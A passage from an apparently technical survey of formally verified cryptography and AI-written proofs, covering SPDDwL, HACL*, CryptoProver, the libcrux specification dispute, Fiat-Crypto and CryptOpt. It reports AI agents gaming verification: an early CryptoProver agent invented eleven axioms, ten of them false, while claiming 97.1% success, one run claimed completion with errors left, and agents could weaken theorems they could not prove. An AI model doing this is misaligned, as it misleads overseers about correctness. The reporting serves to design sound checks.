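| 859 whole-routine theorems | 0 | 0 |

Even at high effort, two-thirds of the answers were not valid HOL Light proof scripts. For the whole-routine theorems, only 48 answers reached execution.

However, the model was tested under much harsher conditions than people face when they write proofs. It had one attempt per theorem, saw only the statement and a small worked example, and could not run HOL Light. The agents that ported CompCert could run Lean and correct their mistakes, and they used newer models. Rao and colleagues allow other set-ups and host a leaderboard, but no later scores seem to have appeared. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what current agents could prove with access to HOL Light.

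The benchmark also keeps the assembly code fixed. The same specifications could be used to grade new routines written by AI, but the model would then have to produce both the code and its proof.

### SPDDwL: an interpreter with its own specification

An instruction-set specification defines what a program's instructions mean and, if the program is an emulator, also what it must do. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had AI agents write an interpreter for the 47 instructions of RV32I, the 32-bit base of RISC-V. Their system, SPDDwL, received the requirements in English, quoted from the RISC-V manual. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote the interpreter's functions in Rocq, the properties those functions should satisfy, and the proofs.

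The JALR instruction adds an offset to a register's value, clears the lowest bit of the sum and jumps to that address. It also saves the old program counter plus 4 as the return address. The agents turned each part of this description into a property, and added that all other registers and the memory stay the same. They also proved properties of the whole interpreter, for example that register x0 always reads as zero.

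The agents finished within 30 minutes without human help. They wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them properties and proofs, and a tool converted the functions into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests, and 12 hours of automated testing with 98.2 million generated inputs caused no crashes or hangs. A run with Dafny instead of Rocq did not finish within 30 minutes. Fang and Xiong attribute the difference to feedback, since Rocq shows which part of a proof remains open, while Dafny's solver just timed out. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared only one run of each.

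The proofs show that the interpreter meets the specification the agents wrote, but that specification could still misstate RISC-V. For example, the instruction BLT jumps if one register is less than another, with both read as signed numbers. When comparing −1 with 1, a real processor would jump, but an interpreter that treated the numbers as unsigned would read −1 as 4,294,967,295 and not jump. If the agents made this mistake in both the function and its property, the proof would still succeed. The 265 tests might not catch the mistake, because a language model wrote them too, and the automated testing looked only for crashes and hangs.

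SPDDwL's agents can also change the specification. If the proving agent repeatedly fails to prove a theorem, it compares the theorem and the code with the English requirement and rewrites whichever it judges to be wrong. This can correct mistakes, but it also lets the agent weaken a theorem it cannot prove, as Paraskevopoulou's and Rinard's agents did.

With a specification given in advance, the agents would have to prove one fixed theorem, that their interpreter and the official Sail model produce the same next state for every machine state and every instruction. The agents could still invent any intermediate properties they needed, and nobody would have to review those properties. Fang and Xiong report no comparison with an official RISC-V model.

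### What the machine models leave out

The trusted base of the elliptic-curve proofs is mainly the processor model, the specification and HOL Light (Amazon Web Services, 2024). s2n-bignum's developers say that HOL Light's trusted kernel is only about 400 lines long and that nobody has found an error in its logic since 2003. The processor model is much larger and deliberately incomplete.

The model describes a single core running one ordinary program, without caches, interrupts, virtual memory or speculative execution (running instructions before knowing whether they are needed). These omissions should not affect the result of an arithmetic routine. A cache, for example, changes how quickly a value arrives but not the value itself. Programs that share memory between cores would also need a specification of the order in which each core sees the others' writes. The model does cover self-modifying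 code, because it keeps instructions in ordinary memory and decodes them again at each step.

Omitting timing has mattered more, because a routine can return the right answer and still reveal a secret key through its running time. Since late 2025, s2n-bignum's developers have added separate proofs that code is constant-time.

The model also makes every address readable, so a routine could read past the end of its input and still satisfy the functional theorem. On a real computer, that read could crash the program. The developers have since added proofs that routines stay within their declared memory, and these proofs cover nearly all the functions that Amazon's main cryptographic library uses.

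The bytes that run may also differ from the bytes in the theorem. mlkem-native's developers report that some x86 assemblers swap the operands of a vector addition to make the code shorter. The sum is the same, but the theorem does not apply to the resulting bytes. In an earlier program built on Jolt's arithmetic, the compiler had chosen different registers and moved an instruction that loads a constant, so Jolt's theorem did not cover that program's copies of the arithmetic either. Jolt now has a tool that searches a finished program for the proved bytes. Finding them does not show that the program executes them, or that it calls them with inputs that meet the precondition.

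## Cryptographic primitives: specifications taken from published standards

A cryptographic primitive is a basic algorithm, such as a cipher, hash function or signature scheme, that programmers use to build secure protocols. Two computers can communicate only if their primitives agree on every bit, so standards bodies publish exact definitions. *ChaCha20 & Poly1305* (RFC 8439; Nir and Langley, 2018) defines the cipher ChaCha20 as a function on bytes and supplies test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. Such a standard does well on all five of Dodds's criteria. It is especially stable, because changing a single bit would leave new programs unable to read messages from old ones.

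A cipher's standard defines the correct output by giving a procedure for computing it, so the formal specification is also a procedure, written for simplicity instead of speed. A cipher has no short equation that could serve as its specification, unlike the multiplication routines in s2n-bignum.

### Transcribing the ChaCha20 quarter-round

ChaCha20 takes a 256-bit key, a block counter and a 96-bit nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. From these it computes 64 bytes that look random, and the sender combines them with the message by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The cipher arranges its inputs and four constants as 16 words of 32 bits, then applies a small function called the quarter-round 80 times, each time to four of the words. Finally, it adds each original word to the word now in its position and writes out each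 sum, lowest byte first.

The quarter-round can be transcribed into Lean almost line by line:

```
def rotl (x n : UInt32) : UInt32 :=
  (x <<< n) ||| (x >>> (32 - n))

def quarterRound (a b c d : UInt32) :=
  let a := a + b
  let d := rotl (d ^^^ a) 16
  let c := c + d
  let b := rotl (b ^^^ c) 12
  let a := a + b
  let d := rotl (d ^^^ a) 8
  let c := c + d
  let b := rotl (b ^^^ c) 7
  (a, b, c, d)
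```

Here + adds modulo 2^32, ^^^ is XOR, and rotl rotates the bits of a word to the left. The RFC's test vector for this function starts from the hexadecimal values a = 11111111, b = 01020304, c = 9b8d6f43 and d = 01234567.

| Steps | Sum | XOR | XOR after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a = 12131415 | 13305172 | d = 51721330 |
| 3 and 4 | c = ecff8273 | edfd8177 | b = d8177edf |
| 5 and 6 | a = ea2a92f4 | bb5881c4 | d = 5881c4bb |
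| 7 and 8 | c = 4581472e | 9d9639f1 | b = cb1cf8ce |

The final values of a, b, c and d match the RFC's expected output. If the transcriber had typed 8 instead of 7 in the last rotation, b would have been 9639f19d and the comparison would have failed.

A transcription can pass this one vector and still be wrong. In a language with unbounded whole numbers, the transcriber has to write the reduction modulo 2^32 explicitly. Only the last of the four sums here exceeds 2^32, so a transcription that omits the reduction from the other three would still pass. It would almost certainly fail the RFC's vectors for the whole cipher, because each block runs the quarter-round 80 times.

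A specification of this kind is executable, so people can run it on test vectors, and they can also use it in a theorem. But the published text can contain mistakes. For example, RFC 8439 corrects errors in its predecessor, RFC 7539 (IETF, 2018).

### HACL*: proving fast code equal to the standard

HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote and verified in F*. Its programmers write each algorithm in Low*, a subset of F* that a compiler called KaRaMeL can translate into C. They prove that the code is memory-safe and that it computes the same function as a simple specification. For ChaCha20, the contract says in essence that after the call

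output = ChaCha20(key, nonce, counter, input),

where the right-hand side is the executable specification.

Fast code often stores its data differently from the specification, and the proof has to relate the two. The ChaCha20 specification describes one block at a time, however many the code computes together. Suppose a processor has registers that each hold eight 32-bit words, and can add two registers position by position in one instruction. Fast code can then compute eight blocks at once, with register i holding word i of every block. If the first block is number n, the proof shows that, at every step, the entries at position j of the 16 registers form the specification's state for block n + j, for each j from 0 to 7. The instructions for adding, XORing and rotating treat each position separately, so each one preserves this match. The proof then shows that the code puts the resulting bytes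 back in order.

Mozilla added HACL* code to NSS, Firefox's security engine (Mozilla, 2017). EverCrypt packages HACL* with verified assembly routines, and the Linux kernel and the Tezos blockchain use its code, according to Microsoft Research's page on HACL*. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that HACL* now has 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which its tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

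The trusted base includes F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler, system libraries and 1,800 lines of handwritten C. Bhargavan, who has worked on the library throughout, reports that in nine years of use its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found errors in the handwritten C, for example in code that handles the byte order of unusual processors.

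### Cryptol and hacspec: one specification for several provers

A specification written in F* is of little use to someone who works in Rocq or Lean. Specifications in Cryptol, a language from Galois for describing cryptographic algorithms, are not tied to one prover. A companion tool translates a Cryptol specification and compiled C or Java code into logical formulas, and any of several solvers can then check that the code matches the specification.

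Hacspec is a subset of Rust, so cryptographic engineers can read and run a specification without learning a proof assistant. Cryspen, which maintains the Rust cryptographic library libcrux, presented hacspec in 2023 together with hax, a tool that translates Rust for provers. Hax can produce F*, Rocq and Lean, though its Lean output is less mature. Because all three are generated from the same source, a specification only has to be corrected once, but each translator becomes part of the trusted base.

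Somebody also has to maintain the collection, because a specification that does not typecheck cannot be used to grade code. A GitHub issue from 2020, still open, reports that most of the Dilithium specifications in one set of Cryptol specifications do not typecheck. Dilithium is a signature scheme.

### CryptoProver: proofs for existing code

An AI system can write the proof for code that people already use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, August 2026) describes CryptoProver, which runs a coding agent under the control of an ordinary program. The paper's main test was on curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that the messaging app Signal uses. The library already had a correctness proof in Verus, an SMT-based verifier for Rust.

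The agent could not change the executable code, the contracts of the public functions or the definitions that those contracts use. It received a trusted library of arithmetic facts with 48 axioms. It had to write the contracts of the internal helper functions and all the proofs that connect those contracts to the public ones.

Agents can safely write these internal contracts because the public ones are fixed. If an internal contract is too weak, the proof of the public function that relies on it fails, and if it is too strong, its own proof fails. In an earlier run, CryptoProver froze the agent's internal contracts between rounds, and the run stopped with 47 gaps. At least two were impossible to close because the agent had stated something false. One statement about arithmetic modulo a prime p held only for numbers in standard form, and it failed for y = p + 1, which represents the same element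 as 1. After that run, the agent could correct its own statements.

| Set-up | Time | API cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 with CryptoProver | 11.4 hours | $466.99 | Complete |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with CryptoProver | 62.3 hours | $856.55 | Complete |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code alone | 7.4 hours | $1,117.17 | Claimed complete, 7 errors left |

In the Fable 5 run with CryptoProver, Verus confirmed 2,031 checks without an error, and the agent added no axioms. Each row in the table is a single run, so the results show what is possible but are weak evidence of typical performance.

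Sun and colleagues report the 11.4 hours alongside the five months three people spent on the original verification, but they say the two figures are not directly comparable. Five months is calendar time, and nobody measured the working hours. The 11.4 hours began after people had supplied the public contracts, the definitions, the trusted library, the list of modules and the order in which to prove them. The files still contained about 5,800 lines of comments from the verified original, including three that described proof strategies. The team had also developed its prompts and checks on the same library.

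The original proof is public, so the model might have been trained on parts of it. But the agent's proof doesn't look like a copy, because it has fewer than half as many lines, and 108 of its 196 proof functions have no counterpart in the original. The agent probably saved a lot of human work, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

A second test used a previously unverified package, chacha20 from the RustCrypto collection of Rust libraries. People wrote and validated a formal version of RFC 8439. Opus 4.8 then completed the proofs in 15 minutes for $4.14, again without changing the code. The theorem covers the portable version of the cipher, but not the versions with vector instructions that most desktop and server processors would normally run. The proofs for both libraries cover functional correctness, but not timing leaks or the strength of the cryptography itself.

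### Eleven invented axioms

An early version of CryptoProver produced a much less reliable result. The team removed every proof from curve25519-dalek, leaving 1,178 gaps, and ran the agent for 52.2 hours at a cost of $1,452. The agent reported that 97.1% of the library's verification conditions held.

A manual audit then found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms that the agent had invented, and ten of these axioms were false. One false axiom, which had no preconditions, made any bytes the compressed form of any point on the elliptic curve. An agent can use such an axiom to "prove" the compression function correct whatever the function does. Five other proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere.

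The prompt forbade adding axioms or damaging other modules, but nothing enforced those instructions. A program did enforce the rule against changing the specification under proof, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. The agent was also capable of honest proofs, since the same model, in a fresh session, proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

The later system keeps the specifications fixed and accepts work only if it passes mechanical checks, whatever the agent reports. Lean's comparator would also have rejected the 11 proofs. Sun and colleagues point out that such checks block only the shortcuts their designers thought of.

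### From Rust to Lean for Ethereum

The Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM Verification Project deals with systems that, like Jolt, prove a program ran correctly. Some of its targets have no standard like RFC 8439, so their specifications come from a library of formalized mathematics. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) worked on eight pieces of code from two such systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. They translated Rust functions into Lean with hax or a similar tool, Aeneas, then stated what each function should return, either by hand or by reference to a definition in the mathematical library. People and AI provers wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them all.

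In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about a function that decides how much one round of Plonky3's procedure may shrink its data. If the current size is 2^10, the final size is 2^4 and the limit per round is 2^3, the function returns 3, the smaller of the remaining distance (10 − 4 = 6) and the limit (3). Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the limit and, when no further input arrives, never exceeds the remaining distance. Both properties matter for the soundness of later rounds, but they are a weak specification because a function that always returned 0 would satisfy them without ever shrinking the data.

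People still had to do the harder parts, such as finding loop invariants and proving that Plonky3's folding step agrees with the mathematical definition of folding a polynomial. This division of labour may already be out of date, because Klaus and colleagues tried the AI provers on only a few problems, and the agents in CryptoProver later worked out many intermediate statements themselves.

The translation from Rust is part of the trusted base. Other researchers had found Rust patterns that hax translates incorrectly, so the team kept to simple functions for which it considered hax reliable. When a tool could not translate a function, the team either repaired the tool or rewrote the function. If the function was rewritten, the theorem is about the rewritten version, and someone has to check that this version matches the code in use.

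### Who checks the transcription?

The developers of a verified library usually transcribe the standard themselves. Test vectors, review and proofs about the code can each expose a mistake in the transcription, but only if someone runs the vectors and runs the prover to completion. A 2026 dispute over libcrux shows what can happen when these checks are skipped.

*Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of hax and F* to verify libcrux's implementation of ML-KEM, the encryption standard that mlkem-native also implements. By 2025, Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal had deployed that code, according to slides from the OpenSSL Conference. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 defects in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs, with nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which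 offers cryptographic audits and whose posts are openly hostile to Cryspen, libcrux's developer. But the posts quote the code in question, so others can check the findings.

| Kind | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | ML-KEM decompression rounds with the wrong constant | Running code was correct |
| Specification | ML-KEM encryption omits a conversion | Running code was correct |
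| Specification | Model of a multiplication instruction squares one input | Running code was correct |
| Proof | A lemma claims that 12-bit values fit in one bit | Running code was correct |
| Unverified code | SHA-3 fallback passes wrong arguments on some Arm processors | Wrong keys and signatures |
| Unverified code | Byte order differs between versions of the code | Decryption failures in Signal |
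| Unverified code | Key generation fixes five bits of the seed | Fewer possible keys |
| Unverified code | A check for an all-zero shared secret is missing | Predictable session keys |
| Unverified code | The message counter wraps around | Repeated nonces |
| Unverified code | A wrapper discards a decryption error | One bad message crashes the program |
| Unverified code | Two checks in ML-DSA signature verification are wrong | Accepts signatures the standard rejects |

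Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes the ML-KEM errors. Decompression turns a d-bit number y back into a number modulo 3,329 by computing 3,329·y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest integer. To round correctly, a program adds half the divisor before dividing:

(3,329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

The specification added 1,664 instead, which is correct for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3,329. For d = 1 and y = 0 the result should be 0, but the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832. For d = 11 and y = 0 it correctly gives 0, so Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in saying that the formula is wrong on every input. The other error is in the specification of encryption, which adds a polynomial in a transformed representation to polynomials in the ordinary one without converting it back.

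These errors change almost every ciphertext, so running the specification on a single official test vector should have exposed them. Trying to complete the proof would also have exposed them, because the code rounds correctly and the specification does not, so the proof could not have succeeded. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that completed proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The mismatch went undetected because the build accepted the module that links code and specification without checking its proofs.

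The false lemma's author had apparently copied it from the one-bit version of the function, although 12-bit values range up to 4,095. The error went undetected for a similar reason. The build skipped the proofs in slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that enabled them. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as verified.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) covers libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a signature standard based on Dilithium. In that code, the specification of a processor's multiplication computes x·x instead of x·y. The post concludes that every proof built on this specification is worthless. This seems too strong, because the post also explains that the solver is given only unproved statements that describe multiplication correctly, not the faulty definition. A proof that uses only those statements would remain valid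 after someone corrected the definition. The error is still dangerous because the definition contradicts the statements, so a proof that used both could establish anything.

The two faulty checks in ML-DSA are in unverified code, and one of them shows a limit of test vectors. In one version of the standard, every number in a signature's response must have an absolute value below 524,092. The program compared the numbers with 1,048,380, but its encoding cannot represent anything above 524,288, so the check never rejected a signature. Honest signers never produce the forbidden values, so test vectors made from valid signatures all pass. Exposing the mistake requires either a deliberately invalid signature or a proof that the code accepts exactly the signatures the standard accepts.

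*On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) describes a counter defect in hpke-rs that a correct specification of the primitive would not have prevented. The counter had 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it returned to zero and the program reused its nonces. ChaCha20 XORs two messages p and q with the same pseudorandom bytes k if they are encrypted under the same key and nonce. An eavesdropper can then XOR the ciphertexts p ⊕ k and q ⊕ k, which cancels k and leaves p ⊕ q. Each encryption on its own still agrees with the ChaCha20 specification. The rule against reusing a nonce applies to the whole series of calls, so it belongs in a specification of the surrounding protocol code.

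### The maintainers' replies

Bhargavan replied on 12 February 2026. He acknowledged two of the defects in unverified code, one of which he had introduced himself, and wrote that not all of libcrux is verified. He also said that no one had found a bug in the verified code and that every change must be re-verified before it is merged. Symbolic Software published the specification errors later the same day. Its account of the build settings contradicts his claim about re-verification, at least for the modules whose proofs the build skipped. Cryspen does not seem to have responded publicly to the specification errors.

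Cryspen repaired much of the unverified code. It fixed the two ML-DSA checks on 4 March, and its advisories in the vulnerability database GCVE credit Kobeissi with reporting the seed and decryption defects. A separate GCVE entry credits Kobeissi with reporting the message counter defect. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

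## Field arithmetic generated from its specification: Fiat-Crypto

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which web browsers use to agree on secret keys, depends on fast arithmetic modulo a large prime. This is called field arithmetic because the integers modulo a prime form a finite field. Curve25519 uses the prime 2^255 − 19, and the older curve P-256 uses a different one. Each prime needs its own code, with separate versions for 32-bit and 64-bit processors, and experts used to write every version by hand.

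Fiat-Crypto, a project begun at MIT, generates the code instead. For P-256 on a 64-bit processor, it takes the prime and the number 64 on its command line and prints a C file. Its developers proved the generator correct in Rocq, so the code it prints is correct by construction. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) describes how the generator works.

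The specification is ordinary arithmetic. Let m be the prime, and let eval(x) be the whole number that a list of machine words x represents. A multiplication routine is correct if

eval(mul(x, y)) mod m = (eval(x) · eval(y)) mod m.

Handwritten code has often failed to meet the specification. Erbsen and colleagues searched bug trackers and other sources for errors in optimized cryptographic code and stopped after finding 26. In one program, one of 16,184 repetitive lines added a carry to the wrong variable. Another bug had at most about one chance in 54 million of being triggered by a random test.

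### Reduction modulo 29 and modulo 2^255 − 19

The product of two numbers can be twice as long as either, so the program has to shrink it again. Dividing by m would be slow. If m is slightly less than a power of two, there is a shortcut. Write m = s − c, where s is the power of two and c is small. Then s leaves remainder c modulo m, so

(a + s·b) mod m = (a + c·b) mod m.

For m = 29, s is 32 and c is 3. The number 700 reduces in three rounds:

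- 700 = 28 + 32·21 becomes 28 + 3·21 = 91.
- 91 = 27 + 32·2 becomes 27 + 3·2 = 33.
- 33 = 1 + 32·1 becomes 1 + 3·1 = 4.

A program can split a number at 32 without dividing. In binary, 700 is 1010111100, where the last five digits (11100) are 28 and the rest (10101) are 21. The intermediate results 91 and 33 also leave remainder 4 modulo 29, so a program can stop reducing at 33, keep calculating with it, and finish the reduction only when it needs the final answer.

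For 2^255 − 19, s is 2^255 and c is 19. A 64-bit register cannot hold a 255-bit number, so the program splits it into five parts of 51 bits, called limbs:

x = x0 + 2^51·x1 + 2^102·x2 + 2^153·x3 + 2^204·x4.

Multiplying x by y gives 25 products of limbs, and the product of xi and yj has weight 2^(51·(i+j)). Since 5·51 = 255, the weight contains a factor of 2^255 whenever i + j is at least 5, and the rule replaces this factor with 19. For example, x1·y4 has weight 2^255, so it moves down to the lowest limb, which becomes

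x0·y0 + 19·(x1·y4 + x2·y3 + x3·y2 + x4·y1).

The other four limbs follow the same pattern. Every limb is now far longer than 51 bits, so the program carries the excess into the next limb. It multiplies the excess from the top limb by 19, as before, and adds it to the lowest limb.

### From the general algorithm to C code

The first stage is choosing the limbs. On a 32-bit processor, the usual choice for 2^255 − 19 is ten limbs, alternately 26 and 25 bits long. Erbsen and colleagues used a short Python script to pick the parameters when they generated code for 80 primes. Nobody had to trust the script, because a bad choice could only make the code slow or make the proof fail.

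A single algorithm covers every prime and every choice of limbs. It represents a number as a list of (weight, value) pairs. For example, 95 could be (16, 5) and (1, 15), because 16·5 + 1·15 = 95. To multiply two numbers, the algorithm multiplies every pair in one list by every pair in the other. To reduce the result, it finds the pairs whose weight is a multiple of s, divides those weights by s, and multiplies the pairs by c. The proofs take only a few lines each because they don't involve 51-bit limbs or any particular prime.

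Running this algorithm directly would be far too slow, since it would build and search lists for every multiplication. The next stage, partial evaluation, carries out in advance every step that depends only on known values, such as the weights and the number of limbs. If two numbers have three limbs each, the general addition program shrinks to three lines:

```
n1 = a1 + b1
n2 = a2 + b2
n3 = a3 + b3
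```

Only the arithmetic on the unknown limbs remains, without the lists. In 2019 the whole process took from tens of seconds to a night per configuration, and it failed for some of the larger primes. *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine* (2022) describes a replacement for this stage that generates essentially the same code 10 to 1,000 times faster.

The proofs so far are about whole numbers of unlimited size, but a machine word can overflow. Bounds analysis therefore computes the range of every intermediate value from the ranges of the inputs. If a1 and b1 can each be as large as 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, which is one too large for a 32-bit word, so the generator assigns a 64-bit word. For Curve25519, if every input limb is below 2^52, the lowest limb of the product is below 77·2^104, which is less than 2^111 and so fits in 128 bits.

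The last stage prints the program as C or another language, such as Go, Rust or Java. The program has no loops or branches.

The shortcut with s and c works poorly for P-256, whose prime is 2^256 − 2^224 + 2^192 + 2^96 − 1. Fiat-Crypto has a second general algorithm, Montgomery reduction, for such primes. It adds a multiple of m that makes the number divisible by a power of two, then divides by that power by dropping the zero bits at the end. With m = 29 and the power 32, it turns 700 into 700 + 20·29 = 1,280, which is 40·32, and keeps 40. The result stands for 700 divided by 32 modulo 29. Programs that use this method store all their numbers in a scaled form so the extra factor cancels.

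The trusted base consists of Rocq, the short statement of the theorem, the code that prints the C program, and the C compiler. The compiler is a real risk, because when Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers after GCC 7.1.1 compiled it incorrectly. The user must also supply the right prime. Someone who typed 2^255 − 17 instead of 2^255 − 19 would get correct code for the wrong modulus, and only a comparison with known results would reveal the mistake.

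### Speed and adoption

Erbsen and colleagues measured how many processor cycles X25519, the key-exchange function based on Curve25519, takes with different field arithmetic.

| Implementation | Cycles |
|---|---|
| amd64-64, handwritten assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat-Crypto with an extra optimization, 64-bit C | 152,195 |
| sandy2x, handwritten vector assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL*, 64-bit C | 154,982 |
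| donna64, handwritten C | 168,502 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 64-bit C | 174,637 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 32-bit C | 310,585 |
| donna32, handwritten C | 529,812 |

The extra optimization computes (19·a)·b instead of 19·(a·b), which avoids a slow 128-bit multiplication. The team added it for this prime only and proved that it doesn't change the result. They do not claim that the order of the five fastest versions is significant, since a new compiler or processor could change it.

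The generated code did less well on P-256. Adding two points on the curve took 1,143 cycles, almost the same as OpenSSL's handwritten C, which took 1,151. OpenSSL's handwritten assembly took about 650, or 550 on processors with newer instructions.

Even so, the maintainers of BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, replaced their handwritten C for both curves. They also generated a 32-bit version for P-256, which they had never thought worth writing by hand. For Curve25519, they ran the generator without consulting its developers and combined the result with handwritten lookup tables. The new version was more than twice as fast, so they retired their assembly code. All major browsers now use code from Fiat-Crypto. The project's slides, *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, estimate that it runs in probably over 95% of browsers' HTTPS connections.

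The deployed files sometimes differ from the generator's output. According to BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography*, a note that accompanies the code, the maintainers edit some 64-bit C files by hand so that additions with carry suit each platform. Fiat-Crypto's theorem does not cover those edits.

### CryptOpt: random search under a verified checker

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) aims to match the speed of handwritten assembly. It takes the straight-line program that Fiat-Crypto produces just before printing and searches for fast x86-64 assembly that does the same thing. The search, which uses no language model, starts with a random valid order of operations and a random choice of instructions. It then repeatedly makes one random change, times both versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one unless it is slower.

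In one example, two small changes cut a program from 17 instructions to 11. The original program had to copy two carries into registers before later additions overwrote the carry flag. Moving one addition earlier let the processor use the first carry immediately. The other change replaced an addition instruction that first had to clear the flag.

Each search tries 200,000 changes. It divides the first 20,000 among 20 different starting programs, then uses the rest on the most promising one. A checker then compares the result with Fiat-Crypto's program. It executes both programs symbolically, puts each value into a standard form, and stores it as a node in a graph. For example, it sorts the terms of a sum, so that x + y and y + x become the same node. If both programs' outputs end at the same nodes, the programs are equivalent.

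Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker correct in Rocq, so nobody has to trust the search. A formal semantics of x86-64 also replaces the C compiler in the trusted base. The check took 0.29 seconds for a Curve25519 multiplication and about five minutes for the slowest routine. CryptOpt is an untrusted generator whose output must pass a formal check, like an AI system whose code has to pass a fixed check.

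On ten processors, CryptOpt's code for multiplication and squaring in nine fields ran on average 1.74 times as fast as the same programs compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as with Clang. It was also 4% faster than the hand-optimized assembly in Bitcoin's cryptographic library. But there CryptOpt started from the library's own C code, which has no Fiat-Crypto counterpart, so the checker could not verify the result.

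BoringSSL also includes assembly from CryptOpt. The BoringSSL maintainers edited the files so that debugging tools can trace function calls, then ran the checker again on the edited versions. Being able to recheck edited code is a practical advantage over a guarantee that covers only a generator's unedited output.

For s2n-bignum's optimized routines, Mazzucato and colleagues needed 19,000 lines of proof to show that the two programs in each of 15 pairs were equivalent. CryptOpt's checker doesn't need a new proof for each program, but it accepts only straight-line code.

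### What AI-written code would have to beat

If a generator already produces correct code, an AI system achieves little by just passing a formal grader. Its code also has to be faster than the generated code, implement something the generator cannot, or cost less.

The time needed to produce the code is probably the hardest thing to improve on. CryptOpt took 20 to 40 hours on one machine to optimize and check all 18 routines, without human help. Fiat-Crypto's C code takes even less time to generate.

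A language model has more room to improve speed. CryptOpt reorders operations and substitutes instructions, but it does not look for a different algorithm. A model could propose one, and the checker would apply the same test to its assembly code as to CryptOpt's. But the checker has only a modest set of algebraic rules, so it might reject a correct program whose formula differs too much from the original. The model would then have to supply a proof as well.

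Recent systems come close to this kind of competition. *AsmEvo* (2026) replaces random changes with a language model that proposes edits to compiled programs for AMD graphics processors. A separate controller measures each edited program's speed and compares its outputs with the original's, but only on selected inputs, so this check is weaker than CryptOpt's. The agents that Ye and colleagues tested on Lean functions had to prove their rewrites equivalent to the originals. Some of these rewrites removed intermediate data structures, much as Fiat-Crypto's partial evaluation removes lists. Neither result shows whether a language model could produce faster code than CryptOpt. A direct test would give both the same field operations, processors, checker and computing budget, and compare the speed of the accepted code.

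AI's clearest advantage so far is its coverage. CryptoProver verified a library that people already use, without replacing its code. The modules that Sun and colleagues gave it included operations on curve points and their encodings, which are built on field arithmetic. Fiat-Crypto does not generate these operations, and a generator does not help a maintainer who wants to keep existing code.

A generator makes sense only where a family of programs shares one derivation. Multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 and modulo 2^127 − 1 differ only in their parameters, so one proof covers both. Developers also generate verified parsers for message formats, which are another such family. ChaCha20 is a single fixed procedure, so a generator for it would have little else to produce. Even within field arithmetic, *Formalization of security* (2026) mentions that other researchers had to extend Fiat-Crypto to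 cover inversion, the operation that replaces division.

The guarantee is also limited to the code that Fiat-Crypto derives. *Set It and Forget It! Turnkey ECC for Instant Integration* (2020) presents ECCKiila, a tool that generates complete elliptic-curve code on top of Fiat-Crypto. Its templates also produce the formulas for adding points, which nobody has verified. In two of the bugs that Erbsen and colleagues collected, in Bitcoin's software and in OpenJDK, the code for adding points missed a special case. Correct field arithmetic could not have prevented these bugs.

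## Constant-time execution as a checkable property of cryptographic code

A timing attack works out a secret from how long a program takes to run. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) lists attacks that recovered RSA keys from OpenSSL and full AES keys in this way. The usual defence is constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secret data.

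### How a comparison gives away a tag

An authentication tag is a short value that accompanies a message and that only someone with the secret key can compute. The receiver computes the correct tag and compares it with the one that arrived. A program might compare them byte by byte and stop at the first mismatch.

An attacker who wants the receiver to accept a forged message needs the right tag. A 16-byte tag has 256^16 = 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. But an attacker who can time the comparison can try all 256 values of the first byte and keep the one that makes the loop run for another round. Repeating this for each byte takes at most 16 · 256 = 4,096 guesses. Real measurements are noisy, but even repeating each guess 1,000 times would take only about four million messages.

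The repaired version always looks at every byte:

```
diff = 0
for i = 0 to 15:
    diff = diff OR (expected[i] XOR received[i])
return diff == 0
```

The XOR of two bytes is 0 only if they are equal, so diff stays 0 only if all 16 pairs match. A mismatch changes the value of diff but not the number of rounds.

### The definition compares two runs

A single run cannot show whether a program is constant-time, because the question is what would have changed if the secret had been different. The definition therefore compares pairs of runs. Let trace(s) be the list of everything that a run from starting state s leaks. A program is constant-time if, for all starting states s and t,

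if s and t agree on the public inputs, then trace(s) = trace(t).

The running time may still depend on public inputs, such as the length of a message. Mazzucato and colleagues compare traces instead of clock cycles because cycle counts depend heavily on the hardware.

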